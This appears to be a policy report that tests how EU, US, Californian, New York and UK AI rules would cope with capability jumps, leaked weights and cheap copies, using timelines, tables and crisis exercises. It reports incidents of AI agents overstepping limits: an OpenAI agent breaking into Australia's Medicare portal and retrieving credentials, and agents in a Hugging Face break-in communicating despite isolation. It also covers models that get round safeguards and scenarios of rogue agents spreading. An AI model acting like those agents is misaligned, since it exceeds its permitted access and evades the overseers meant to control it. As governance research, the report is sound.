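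It is also unclear who would take charge. The NSA designates models, CAISI has the testing staff, and the Commerce Department sent the June letter. In October, Trump put a four-member Super Intelligence Force in charge of coordinating AI policy, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Cooperation can work very quickly when a company and an official trust each other, but the dispute over Fable suggests that it can falter without that trust.

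### California's and New York's laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely.

| Part | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Trigger | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | The same |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | The same |
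| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Under SB 53, large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Unlike the federal order, SB 53 therefore gives California a mandatory source of information about models that a company may never release.

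The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. If a dangerous ability appears the day after a summary is sent, the California office may not read about it for three months. By then, the model in the EU timetable would have reached its release day. The office receives only a summary, and it can't order the company to stop.

Agencies in the two states have only limited power to adapt the laws. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will review the definitions each year and recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them. New York's new office can make rules to carry out the Act, but the legislature would have to change the compute threshold.

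### A cheap model and a stolen one

California's threshold stops covering dangerous models sooner than the EU's because it is ten times higher. In the earlier example, training a model with the dangerous ability takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the state threshold. A sudden fivefold gain in efficiency lets a newcomer build the model without any duty under either law. Without a sudden gain, the threshold works for about 18 months if training efficiency triples each year, and about eight months if it improves tenfold a year.

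If legislators need two years to change the threshold, the rule fails even at the slower rate of progress. If they could change it in one year, the rule would survive a sudden gain of about 1.7-fold at the slower rate, but at the faster rate it would fail even without a sudden gain. A higher threshold spares more developers from paperwork, which was a reasonable aim for a first law, but it leaves legislators very little time to act.

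The revenue test means that California's law can also miss a newcomer. Under SB 53, a firm with $30 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model and must report critical incidents. But it doesn't have to publish a risk framework or send summaries about internal use, and it isn't subject to the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers. The test also uses the previous year's revenue. If the firm's revenue reached $600 million in 2027, it wouldn't become a large developer until January 2028, regardless of how dangerous its model was before then.

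SB 53 counts the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer that discovers a stolen copy on day 5 has nothing to report under that heading until someone is hurt. The EU's code of practice is stricter and makes the theft itself reportable within five days. New York's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, but it also starts only when the company discovers the theft.

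The same wording matters when a model escapes from a test. SB 53 covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported such harm from the Hugging Face break-in. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the break-in didn't meet that description, although its agents communicated when they were supposed to be kept separate.

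As in the EU, the duties stay with the company that lost the weights and don't pass to someone who only copies them. A business that modifies the copy may take on duties in California, where the original training can count together with the modification. This might lead a law-abiding company to comply, but a criminal one will ignore it.

### Federal preemption and the bills in Congress

Congress can override (preempt) state laws, but an executive order alone can't. In December 2025 Trump therefore ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration has also asked Congress for a national standard. In October 2026, companies and legislators were still discussing bills that would override state rules, so California's law remained in force and New York's was due to take effect in January.

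If Congress overrode these laws without replacing them, the country would lose its only mandatory reports on the catastrophic risks of internal use. A federal law that required the same reports at a lower threshold would be an improvement, because a developer couldn't avoid it by staying out of particular states.

Several proposals would go further than the June order. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argues that people should be able to see and question AI governance. Because the House's draft SAFE AI Act includes tests before internal use, it would also cover prototypes like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. The Congressional Research Service mentions a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set out transparency rules and security testing.

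The tech industry coalition Chamber of Progress has called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards when Democrats take over the majority in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Any bill Congress passes will need Trump's signature unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override his veto.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough"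 and promised to rewrite it.

In June, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, and that there should be protection against political favouritism. The draft provides that protection by putting a judge between officials and the company. The letter of 12 June gives Anthropic a clear reason to want one.

### Whether a court could act in time

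A federal court can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks for it, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. In the timetable above, a court could stop a release on day 90 if officials had finished their evaluation by day 89.

Proving the danger would be harder. After a six-month jump, officials could probably show that a model was better at hacking, but they might struggle to show that catastrophe was imminent. After an 18-month jump, their tests might be too easy to measure the danger, leaving them with less evidence of a greater risk. Imminence would be especially hard to show for biological weapons, because someone who learned from a model how to make one might still need months to obtain materials and do the work. A judge could find that the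 harm was too distant to justify an order, even though withholding the model was the best chance to prevent it.

Congress could change this by letting a judge order a short delay on weaker evidence. For example, the government might have to show only that a model had passed a specified danger level and that evaluators needed 30 more days. The company could still challenge the order, and a longer ban would require stronger proof.

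A court order also binds only people the court can identify and reach. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The first order came almost at once, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. If a thief or a foreign developer posts a model's weights, even an order issued the same day may come too late to stop them from spreading.

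### The Federal Trade Commission as a fallback

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not need an AI law to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry it began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

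This power covers some of what the AI rules miss. It has no compute threshold or revenue test, so the FTC can investigate a small firm that sells a cheap, dangerous model. It can also give voluntary promises some legal force. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its models, as the September accord requires, but none does, the FTC may be able to treat the claim as deception. A company that promised nothing would be harder to pursue, and the FTC would have to argue that its conduct was unfair.

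The FTC is a poor substitute for a regulator in an emergency, though. It generally learns of a problem from complaints, news reports or disclosures, and its current inquiry was still gathering evidence months after the incidents. It has little power over an anonymous thief or a foreign laboratory that gives its weights away. Its penalties and settlements won't stop a model that is already doing harm, but they may persuade other companies to take more care before the next shock.

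## Testing the UK AI Security Institute

Britain relies on the AI Security Institute, a technical body rather than a regulator, to monitor frontier models. The institute tests models with their developers' consent and reports its findings to the developers and to ministers. The test applied to the EU's AI Act was whether an authority gets a dangerous model held back before it harms outsiders. The institute can't pass that test on its own, because it can't license a model, fine a company or stop a release. It can still pass a more modest test, which is whether ministers and the people who defend important computer systems learn of a dangerous ability before attackers can use it.

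### The institute's footing

The government set up the institute in November 2023 without an Act of Parliament, so ministers can rename, move or close it without one. They renamed it in 2025. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dismantled the science department that ran it and gave responsibility for the institute to an AI Taskforce that reports directly to him, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). The shorter chain of command may help in an emergency.

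The institute grew out of a body that started with £100 million in 2023. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, notes that Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute has attracted top technical staff despite paying less than private companies, and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Its access to models depends on goodwill and cooperation agreements, such as a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

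### How Britain registered Claude Mythos Preview

*Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. The institute gave Mythos Preview two kinds of cyber test. One was capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

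The other tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must combine many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates the 32-step attack that the institute later used to compare open-weight models. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It never finished the second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves the computers that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

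The AI Security Institute couldn't tell whether the model could attack a well-defended company, because the ranges had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute also noted that scores were still rising when each attempt reached its computing limit, so an attacker who could afford more computing might do better.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. By 15 April, ministers were citing the institute's tests in a national warning to business leaders, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Jarvis, 2026). The tests may have taken longer than those eight days, because the institute had early access to the model and its published evaluation doesn't give the date access began.

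The first results also understated the jump. In mid-May the institute reported that a newer version had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Britain noticed the jump in about a week but took five weeks to learn more about its size.

A larger jump would be harder to measure. One model had finished both ranges, and a model 18 months ahead of it could at most finish them every time. The institute had already warned that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models, and it planned harder ones with active monitoring. Top scores on the old ranges would still be enough for an early warning, but ministers wouldn't know how serious the danger was.

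### Advice that a developer can ignore

In June the institute tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch. A member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around their safeguards, including some that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The exchange is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The minister confirmed the tests but didn't address the alleged flaws. Anthropic may have fixed some of them before launch. If the peer's account is right, the institute found the problem in time but had no way to delay the release.

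The American government then stopped both models with a single letter. British ministers could only stay in touch with Washington and advise companies at home. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, stated the British position as a request to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

### When access comes late

In September the institute also lost its early access to new models. Anthropic left it out of pre-release testing for the first time, withholding Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. An official told Politico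 this was "because they're American companies", and the White House said it wanted to secure US systems first.

Washington had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from Politico's report. It lasted at least 32 days if counted from the first reports about Mythos 5.1, on 9 September.

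The effect of such a delay depends on how much time the institute had to spare. Suppose a company sees a dangerous ability on day 0 and releases the model on day 90, as in the EU and US examples. Suppose also the institute normally gets the model on day 60 and needs two weeks to test it and warn ministers, the same amount of time Z.ai gave its security partners to evaluate GLM-5.3.

| Delay in access | Institute gets the model | Ministers get the results | Compared with release |
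| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Day 60 | Day 74 | 16 days before |
| 17 days | Day 77 | Day 91 | 1 day after |
| 32 days | Day 92 | Day 106 | 16 days after |

The breakpoint is a delay of 16 days, and the September interruption was longer than that by either count. If the institute needed only one week for its tests, it could tolerate a 17-day delay but not a 32-day one. Even the 16 days in the first row would leave defenders little time, because the software maintainers in the earlier example needed four months to fix the worst flaws.

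### Downloaded models and new developers

One advantage of open-weight models for the institute is that it doesn't need anyone's permission to test them. It could measure the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without needing approval from the Chinese developers or the White House. It can also repeat the tests for as long as it likes, because no company can withdraw the model halfway through.

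Attackers can download an openly released model the day it comes out. If the institute needs two weeks to test the model, its warning comes two weeks after attackers get the new capability, and nobody in Britain can recall the files. The institute could warn people earlier only if the developer invited it to test the model before release.

After a public leak, the institute's lawyers might want the owner's permission before its staff used the stolen files. If the theft is secret, the institute has nothing to download and depends on the victim to report it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, a House of Commons report published on 18 November 2026, lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

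If the cost of training dangerous models collapsed, the institute's agreements would become inadequate before its tests became useless. A start-up that could suddenly train such a model would have no relationship with the institute and might not know whom to call. Once the start-up sold access, the institute could test the model as a customer, but it would have missed the chance to test before release and would have to work around the safeguards. If each evaluation took four people a month, as assumed for Brussels and Washington, testing 20 such models within a month would occupy 80 specialists. As with the American agreements, there is no specific fall in costs at which the arrangement would fail.

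### Who else in Britain could act

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on defending their systems. It worked with the government on advice to companies and regulators about Mythos and has published guidance with the institute on preparing for frontier AI. This advice doesn't depend on who holds a model, so it remains useful after a leak or an open release.

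After testing Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute pointed organisations to Cyber Essentials, a scheme the National Cyber Security Centre runs to help them guard against common online threats, whether or not the attacker uses AI. The institute also stressed basics such as installing security updates regularly and controlling who can access a system. In the June exchange recorded in Hansard, the minister said that many basic protections make the new models less effective. That is encouraging for a mild shock, but a jump that produced a new kind of attack would make the standard advice less effective, and the centre can't force a developer to withdraw the model behind it.

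Ministers prefer to leave binding rules to sector regulators, who know their sectors' risks best. A financial regulator, for instance, can restrict how a bank uses a model, but it has no such power over a criminal who uses the same model to attack the bank, or over the developer who released it.

Emergency powers could fill part of the gap. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations if an emergency has happened or is about to happen and existing law would be too slow or too weak. The Act covers threats of serious damage to human welfare, including disruption to energy, money or communications. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. In principle, ministers could order British hosting companies to shut down a model the same day.

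These powers suit an attack in progress much better than an alarming test result. After a six-month jump, ministers would struggle to show that an emergency was about to happen. They didn't use the powers even during the coronavirus pandemic. An order would also do little about a model running on computers abroad.

The government started preparing for AI emergencies in the autumn. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the NCSC and the institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments normally plan for. Officials would also consider how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses. Two pilots had already used frontier AI to find and help fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. These fixes will be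 useful whichever shock comes, and they don't require developers' agreement.

### The dispute over a British law

The government has not put its promised AI bill before Parliament. On 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). His comments followed a week of warnings about AI from the head of MI6 and the prime minister. Reynolds sees little use in one country legislating alone while American and Chinese companies build the models (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*).

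Mythos Preview is the best evidence for the voluntary approach. In April the EU had a binding law that it couldn't yet enforce and Britain had none, yet the British institute was the one that got early access. Trust can bring faster and deeper access than a legal demand, as with the American testing agreements.

The case against is that the same goodwill may disappear when it is most needed, because a developer has the strongest commercial reason to refuse or shorten a test when it expects bad results or is racing a competitor. After the Hugging Face break-in, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The business committee's list of gaps includes the lack of any legal right to examine models or power to stop them, and weak safeguards for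 irreversible releases.

The government seems undecided. In October it proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The proposal is hard to reconcile with what Reynolds said in December. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had already described ministers as struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

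Reynolds is right that Britain has limited leverage, since a developer could launch late in Britain or not at all. But the September interruption happened without any British law to provoke it, so keeping testing voluntary doesn't secure access either. A legal right to test models would help most against a reluctant company. It would have helped much less in September, when Anthropic would have faced opposite demands from the British and American governments and had far more to lose by defying the American one.

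### What other countries' institutes would learn

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like the institute, often with British help. Their international network is a forum for technical cooperation, and no treaty obliges its members to warn each other if they find a dangerous ability in a model. A member that tests an unreleased model may also need the developer's permission to share the results.

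In April, other governments approached Britain after the institute evaluated Mythos Preview. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many of them wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). At the institutes' July meeting, Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluating models. Shared methods let other countries test a model sooner once they have it. Several institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation software.

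None of this gives another country the model itself or guarantees a private warning before the results are public. In September the United States, a member of the network, tried to keep new models from the British institute until its own agencies had finished with them. Friendly governments may still pass urgent warnings through intelligence channels, but these are favours, and someone testing the rule can't count them as part of it. Without such a warning, an institute that has no early access learns of a jump when the developer announces it publicly.

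## Running the three shocks together

Testing one shock at a time shows which shock made a rule fail, but not how one shock makes another worse. LLaMA leaked in 2023 without causing a catastrophe, but it was bad at hacking by today's standards. Claude Mythos Preview was excellent at it, but Anthropic kept the model from the public. A regulator can't learn much from either event about a model that is both far ahead of the trend and free to download.

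A jump makes a model more valuable to thieves. Open-weight models usually lag the frontier by six months, so someone who steals an ordinary frontier model is about six months ahead of the public. If the stolen model is 18 months ahead of the trend and everyone else progresses at the normal pace, the thief is about 24 months ahead. The lab may have planned its security for thieves with much less to gain.

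A leak of a model's weights makes the model cheaper to copy. A competitor no longer needs accounts with the developer to distil the model, and can skip most of the training by starting from the weights.

Cheap copies can then overwhelm the people who evaluate models. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit would need three months to examine 20 models with its usual tests. If a large capability jump makes those tests too easy, and harder ones take two months per model instead of one, the same work takes six months. Running the shocks separately would have given two months for the jump (one model, harder tests) and three for the cost collapse (20 models, usual tests).

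### A 60-day case

Suppose the case begins in February 2027, with New York's law in force and the other rules as they stood in December 2026. The lab is American, follows the EU's code of practice and takes part in every voluntary arrangement.

- **Day 0:** The lab finds that an internal model is 18 months above the trend, including at hacking. Training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the lab plans to release the model on day 90.
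- **Day 20:** Somebody posts the weights publicly, and the lab notices the same day.
- **Day 30:** Attackers have the model running on rented hardware and begin their first serious attacks.
- **Day 45:** A small firm unknown to regulators starts selling an equally capable model. It also publishes its training method, which used a fiftieth of the compute, or 10²⁵ FLOP.
- **Day 60:** Twenty more firms have announced copies.

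These dates are invented, and a tester should vary them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how long an actor would need to reach a given capability from different starting points, so nobody can say whether 25 days between the leak and the cheap copy is realistic.

An action to keep the weights secret can change the outcome until day 19, one to warn defenders before the attacks until day 29, and one to stop the small firm from publishing its method until day 44. The table uses the legal deadlines and assumed working times from the tests of each regime.

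| Action | Day it happens | Last useful day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU: order on the lab's internal use, if the lab volunteers its result on day 0 | 67 | 19 |
| EU: lab's report of the leak | 25 | 29 |
| EU: urgent restriction on the small firm's model | 47 | 44 |
| EU: lower compute threshold, if work starts on day 45 | About 225 | 44 |
| US: Commerce Department letter to the lab, sent when the leak becomes public | 20 | 19 |
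| US: end of the 30-day federal review | 90 | 19 |
| California: lab's next summary of internal risks | Up to 90 | 19 |
| California: lab's report of the leak, if an attack on day 30 injures someone | 31 to 45 | 29 |
| New York: lab's report of the leak, if it counts as a safety incident | 23 | 29 |
| UK: results of the planned test before release | 74 | 19 |
| UK: warning to ministers after testing the leaked copy | 34 | 29 |

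Only the reports to the AI Office and to New York arrive in time, and they describe a leak that is already in the news. Defenders would learn more from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, but those results come five days too late. If the institute needed one week instead of two, it could warn ministers on day 27.

An authority would have to know about the model before day 20 to keep the weights secret, and no regime requires the lab to report a test result that quickly. Even an early report might not help. The EU's full procedure would end 47 days after the leak, and an urgent restriction would have no effect on a model that isn't on the market. The Commerce Department could send a letter on day 0, but it would restrict foreign nationals' access without securing the files.

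The US clearinghouse for software flaws isn't in the table because it has no cut-off day. Each fix helps whenever it arrives. The clearinghouse can start coordinating fixes on day 20, but if software maintainers need five months after a leak, as in the earlier example, they won't finish until about day 170.

The combined case also reveals a legal problem that separate tests would miss. If the small firm trained its model from scratch, it is a provider under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission can act against it. If it adapted the leaked weights, it stayed far below the Act's one-third limit for modified models, so the Commission may have no power over it. In California, by contrast, a model trained from scratch with 10²⁵ FLOP is well below the threshold, but an adapted model can exceed it because the original training can also count.

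### What fails first in each regime

| Regime | Assumption that fails first | Shock that breaks it | What still works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute thresholds | A dangerous model takes more compute than the threshold | Cost collapse | Identifying the first developer |
| EU AI Act | The last Model Report describes roughly what the lab will build next | Capability jump | The theft report, fines on the lab, and urgent orders to any firm that counts as a provider |
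| US federal arrangements | The lab still controls the model when the review begins | Leak | The clearinghouse, and letters to companies that officials can identify |
| California's SB 53 | Little changes between two summaries of internal risks | Capability jump | Duties on a firm that adapts the leaked weights |
| New York's RAISE Act | A report after the theft leaves time to act | Leak | The 72-hour report, as an official record of what the lab lost |
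| UK AI Security Institute | The institute gets the model before attackers do | Leak | Tests of the leaked copy, and advice to defenders |

After the leak, distributing fixes and advising defenders work best. Powers over companies remain useful against the small firm and its imitators, but only if officials can find these companies and show that the law covers them.

### What crisis exercises have found

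Both tables assume that officials recognise the crisis at once, agree on who is in charge and use their powers without hesitating. Role-playing the case can show whether they would.

RAND's European branch worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila to run the published exercises closest to this case. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so the officials lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

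The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They couldn't assess FlowGPT independently and relied on what its developer chose to tell them. They were also reluctant to act against a company their own government had publicly funded. The sessions had two turns and no running clock, so they are better evidence of which decisions are hard than of how long those decisions would take.

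RAND also has an American series, Infinite Potential, which had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven, one of the researchers involved. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which participants played advisers to the US president. Participants first heard that a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

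The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war that called for a forceful response, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to contain it. They saw no way to prepare for both, though some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. Officials would have the same difficulty on day 30 of the invented case, since anyone who had downloaded the model could be behind an attack.

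About 50 people took part in the four sessions. Only about a third were current or former officials, and most of those were in the last session. Experts briefed the players at the start of each turn, and in the second briefing they told them who was responsible. Real officials might have spent weeks trying to find that out. RAND also told the players to assume that technology and world politics had hardly changed.

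A larger set of exercises covered several actors acquiring the same dangerous ability, as happens after day 45. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-designed virus caused a pandemic while governments and other groups raced to get similar weapons. Participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted ways to monitor who else was gaining the ability. They were torn between restricting AI models and focusing on the people likely to misuse them.

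Other organisations have combined shocks. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI lab, then added signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025, and describes its findings as preliminary. These exercises are good for finding out what officials lack, but checking the dates in the first table requires an exercise that measures time.

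### A proposed early-warning system and its measures

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposed such exercises in July as part of an early-warning system for models that labs use internally. They would measure four things:

- **Time to triage:** how long officials take to decide how serious a report is and who should handle it.
- **Mitigation uptake:** how widely the people at risk adopt the protective measures.
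- **Dwell time:** how long a compromise lasts before someone ends it.
- **Disclosure quality:** how complete and accurate the reports are.

The system has two layers. In the first, lab staff, outside testers and researchers report dangerous abilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, who passes each report to a group of specialists in that danger. These groups agree in advance how to respond. In the second layer, each internal model gets scores for its possible impact, how thoroughly people have tested it and how reliably it behaves safely under pressure. A worse score brings stricter controls, such as cutting the model off from other networks.

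The impact score multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and reach, each rated from 0 to 1. In Mehta's example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP has an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, so it scores 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the lab has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the coordinator uses the upper estimates of 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. Using the upper estimates keeps labs from benefiting when they withhold details. Here it raises the score to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the illustrative cut-off of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest controls.

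In the 60-day case, this system would help most between day 0 and day 19. Controls can tighten as soon as the model passes a preset danger level, and the lab might isolate the model before anyone copied it. After the leak, the model's reach would approach 1 and its score would rise sharply, but the controls would still apply only to the lab. The small firm might get a low score because it used so little compute. Mehta specifies "effective" compute, which could correct for better training methods, but someone would first have to estimate that correction for a firm unknown to regulators.

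Nobody has tested the system yet. Mehta envisages a voluntary pilot, assumes that the major labs will comply, and acknowledges that untested scores could give false assurance. A government could also misuse the reports to monitor or coerce the labs. The four measures are still useful without the rest of the proposal, because a tester can apply them to real incidents as well as exercises.

### How long the news took in Australia

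In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). When it had trouble getting the figures, it found a way into the non-public part of the system. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

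Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to an email to the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
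| From the email's arrival to the agency noticing it | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email's arrival to the prime minister's office hearing of the breach | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

The news took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, which the agency's security team checked once a day. In that email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but Gibson relays a later OpenAI statement that the agent had retrieved some. First reports are often wrong, so a tester should allow time for corrections. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company admitted it should have notified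 the government promptly.

These delays change the 60-day case. If the lab took 29 days to share its test result, the authorities would hear about the model nine days after the leak, even though the lab had volunteered the information. If reports then took nine days to reach senior officials, New York's would arrive on day 32 and the EU's on day 34, both after the attacks had started.

This check is pessimistic because the breach was the first of its kind in Australia and had ended long before OpenAI found it, whereas ministers would learn of a public leak of the world's most capable model from the news within hours. OpenAI also took only five days to come forward in the Hugging Face case. A tester should run the case with both short and long delays and note which results change.

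### Running the case with people

At four minutes for each simulated day, the 60-day case takes four hours. The US cybersecurity agency CISA's first AI incident exercise with companies also lasted four hours and focused partly on opportunities to share information, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. The lab, each regulator and the defenders should sit in separate rooms, while an observer records when each group learns something and when it acts.

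Each room should receive only information that has reached it by that day through a legal report, a news story or another player. The easiest mistake is to give everyone the same briefing at the same time. The organisers should hold messages back for realistic periods, and some early messages should contain errors.

Organisers may also assume that regulators talk to each other. After a NATO exercise with several disruptions at once, one participant concluded that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other", according to a brief by the Washington think tank FDD (2026). The players had trouble coordinating across time zones even though they belonged to one alliance. In the 60-day case, New York's report on day 23 helps London only if someone in New York thinks to send it and is allowed to.

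Players who know the scenario can make a regime look far better prepared than it is. Someone who expects the weights to leak on day 20 will ask about the lab's security on day 1. The organisers should keep the dates secret, recruit new players for each session and change the order of the shocks. Some sessions should have no leak. If the players demand the same emergency measures in those sessions, they are reacting to being in an exercise rather than to the evidence.

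## Choosing repairs and testing them again

A repair should change the answer to at least one of the four questions from no to yes: whether the rule detects the event, whether it covers the actor, whether anyone can act in time, and whether the action can still change the outcome. Every repair also burdens people in the years when no shock comes. A tester who records only the improvements will therefore recommend every repair.

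### Three triggers applied to three models

If a dangerous model never triggers a rule, legislators can change the trigger. Suppose they are choosing between a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, and a capability trigger for any model that scores at least 60 on a standard hacking test. Model A had the largest training run so far, at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the moving threshold is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

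| Model | Training compute | Hacking score | Fixed trigger | Moving trigger | Capability trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, a large company's flagship | 4 × 10²⁷ | 80 | Applies | Applies | Applies after a test |
| B, an office assistant | 2 × 10²⁶ | 45 | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| C, a start-up's coding model | 2 × 10²⁵ | 70 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies if somebody tests it |

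The fixed trigger flags B unnecessarily and misses C. The moving trigger spares B's developer the paperwork but also misses C. Only the capability trigger distinguishes C from B, but it can't do so until someone has trained and tested C, whereas both compute triggers can apply before training starts.

Suppose somebody publishes a scaffold that adds 20 points to every model's score. B now scores 65 and is dangerous. The capability trigger detects this only if somebody repeats the test. The fixed trigger's earlier false alarm is now useful because the authority already has B's developer on file and knows whom to call, whereas under the moving trigger it may not know that B exists.

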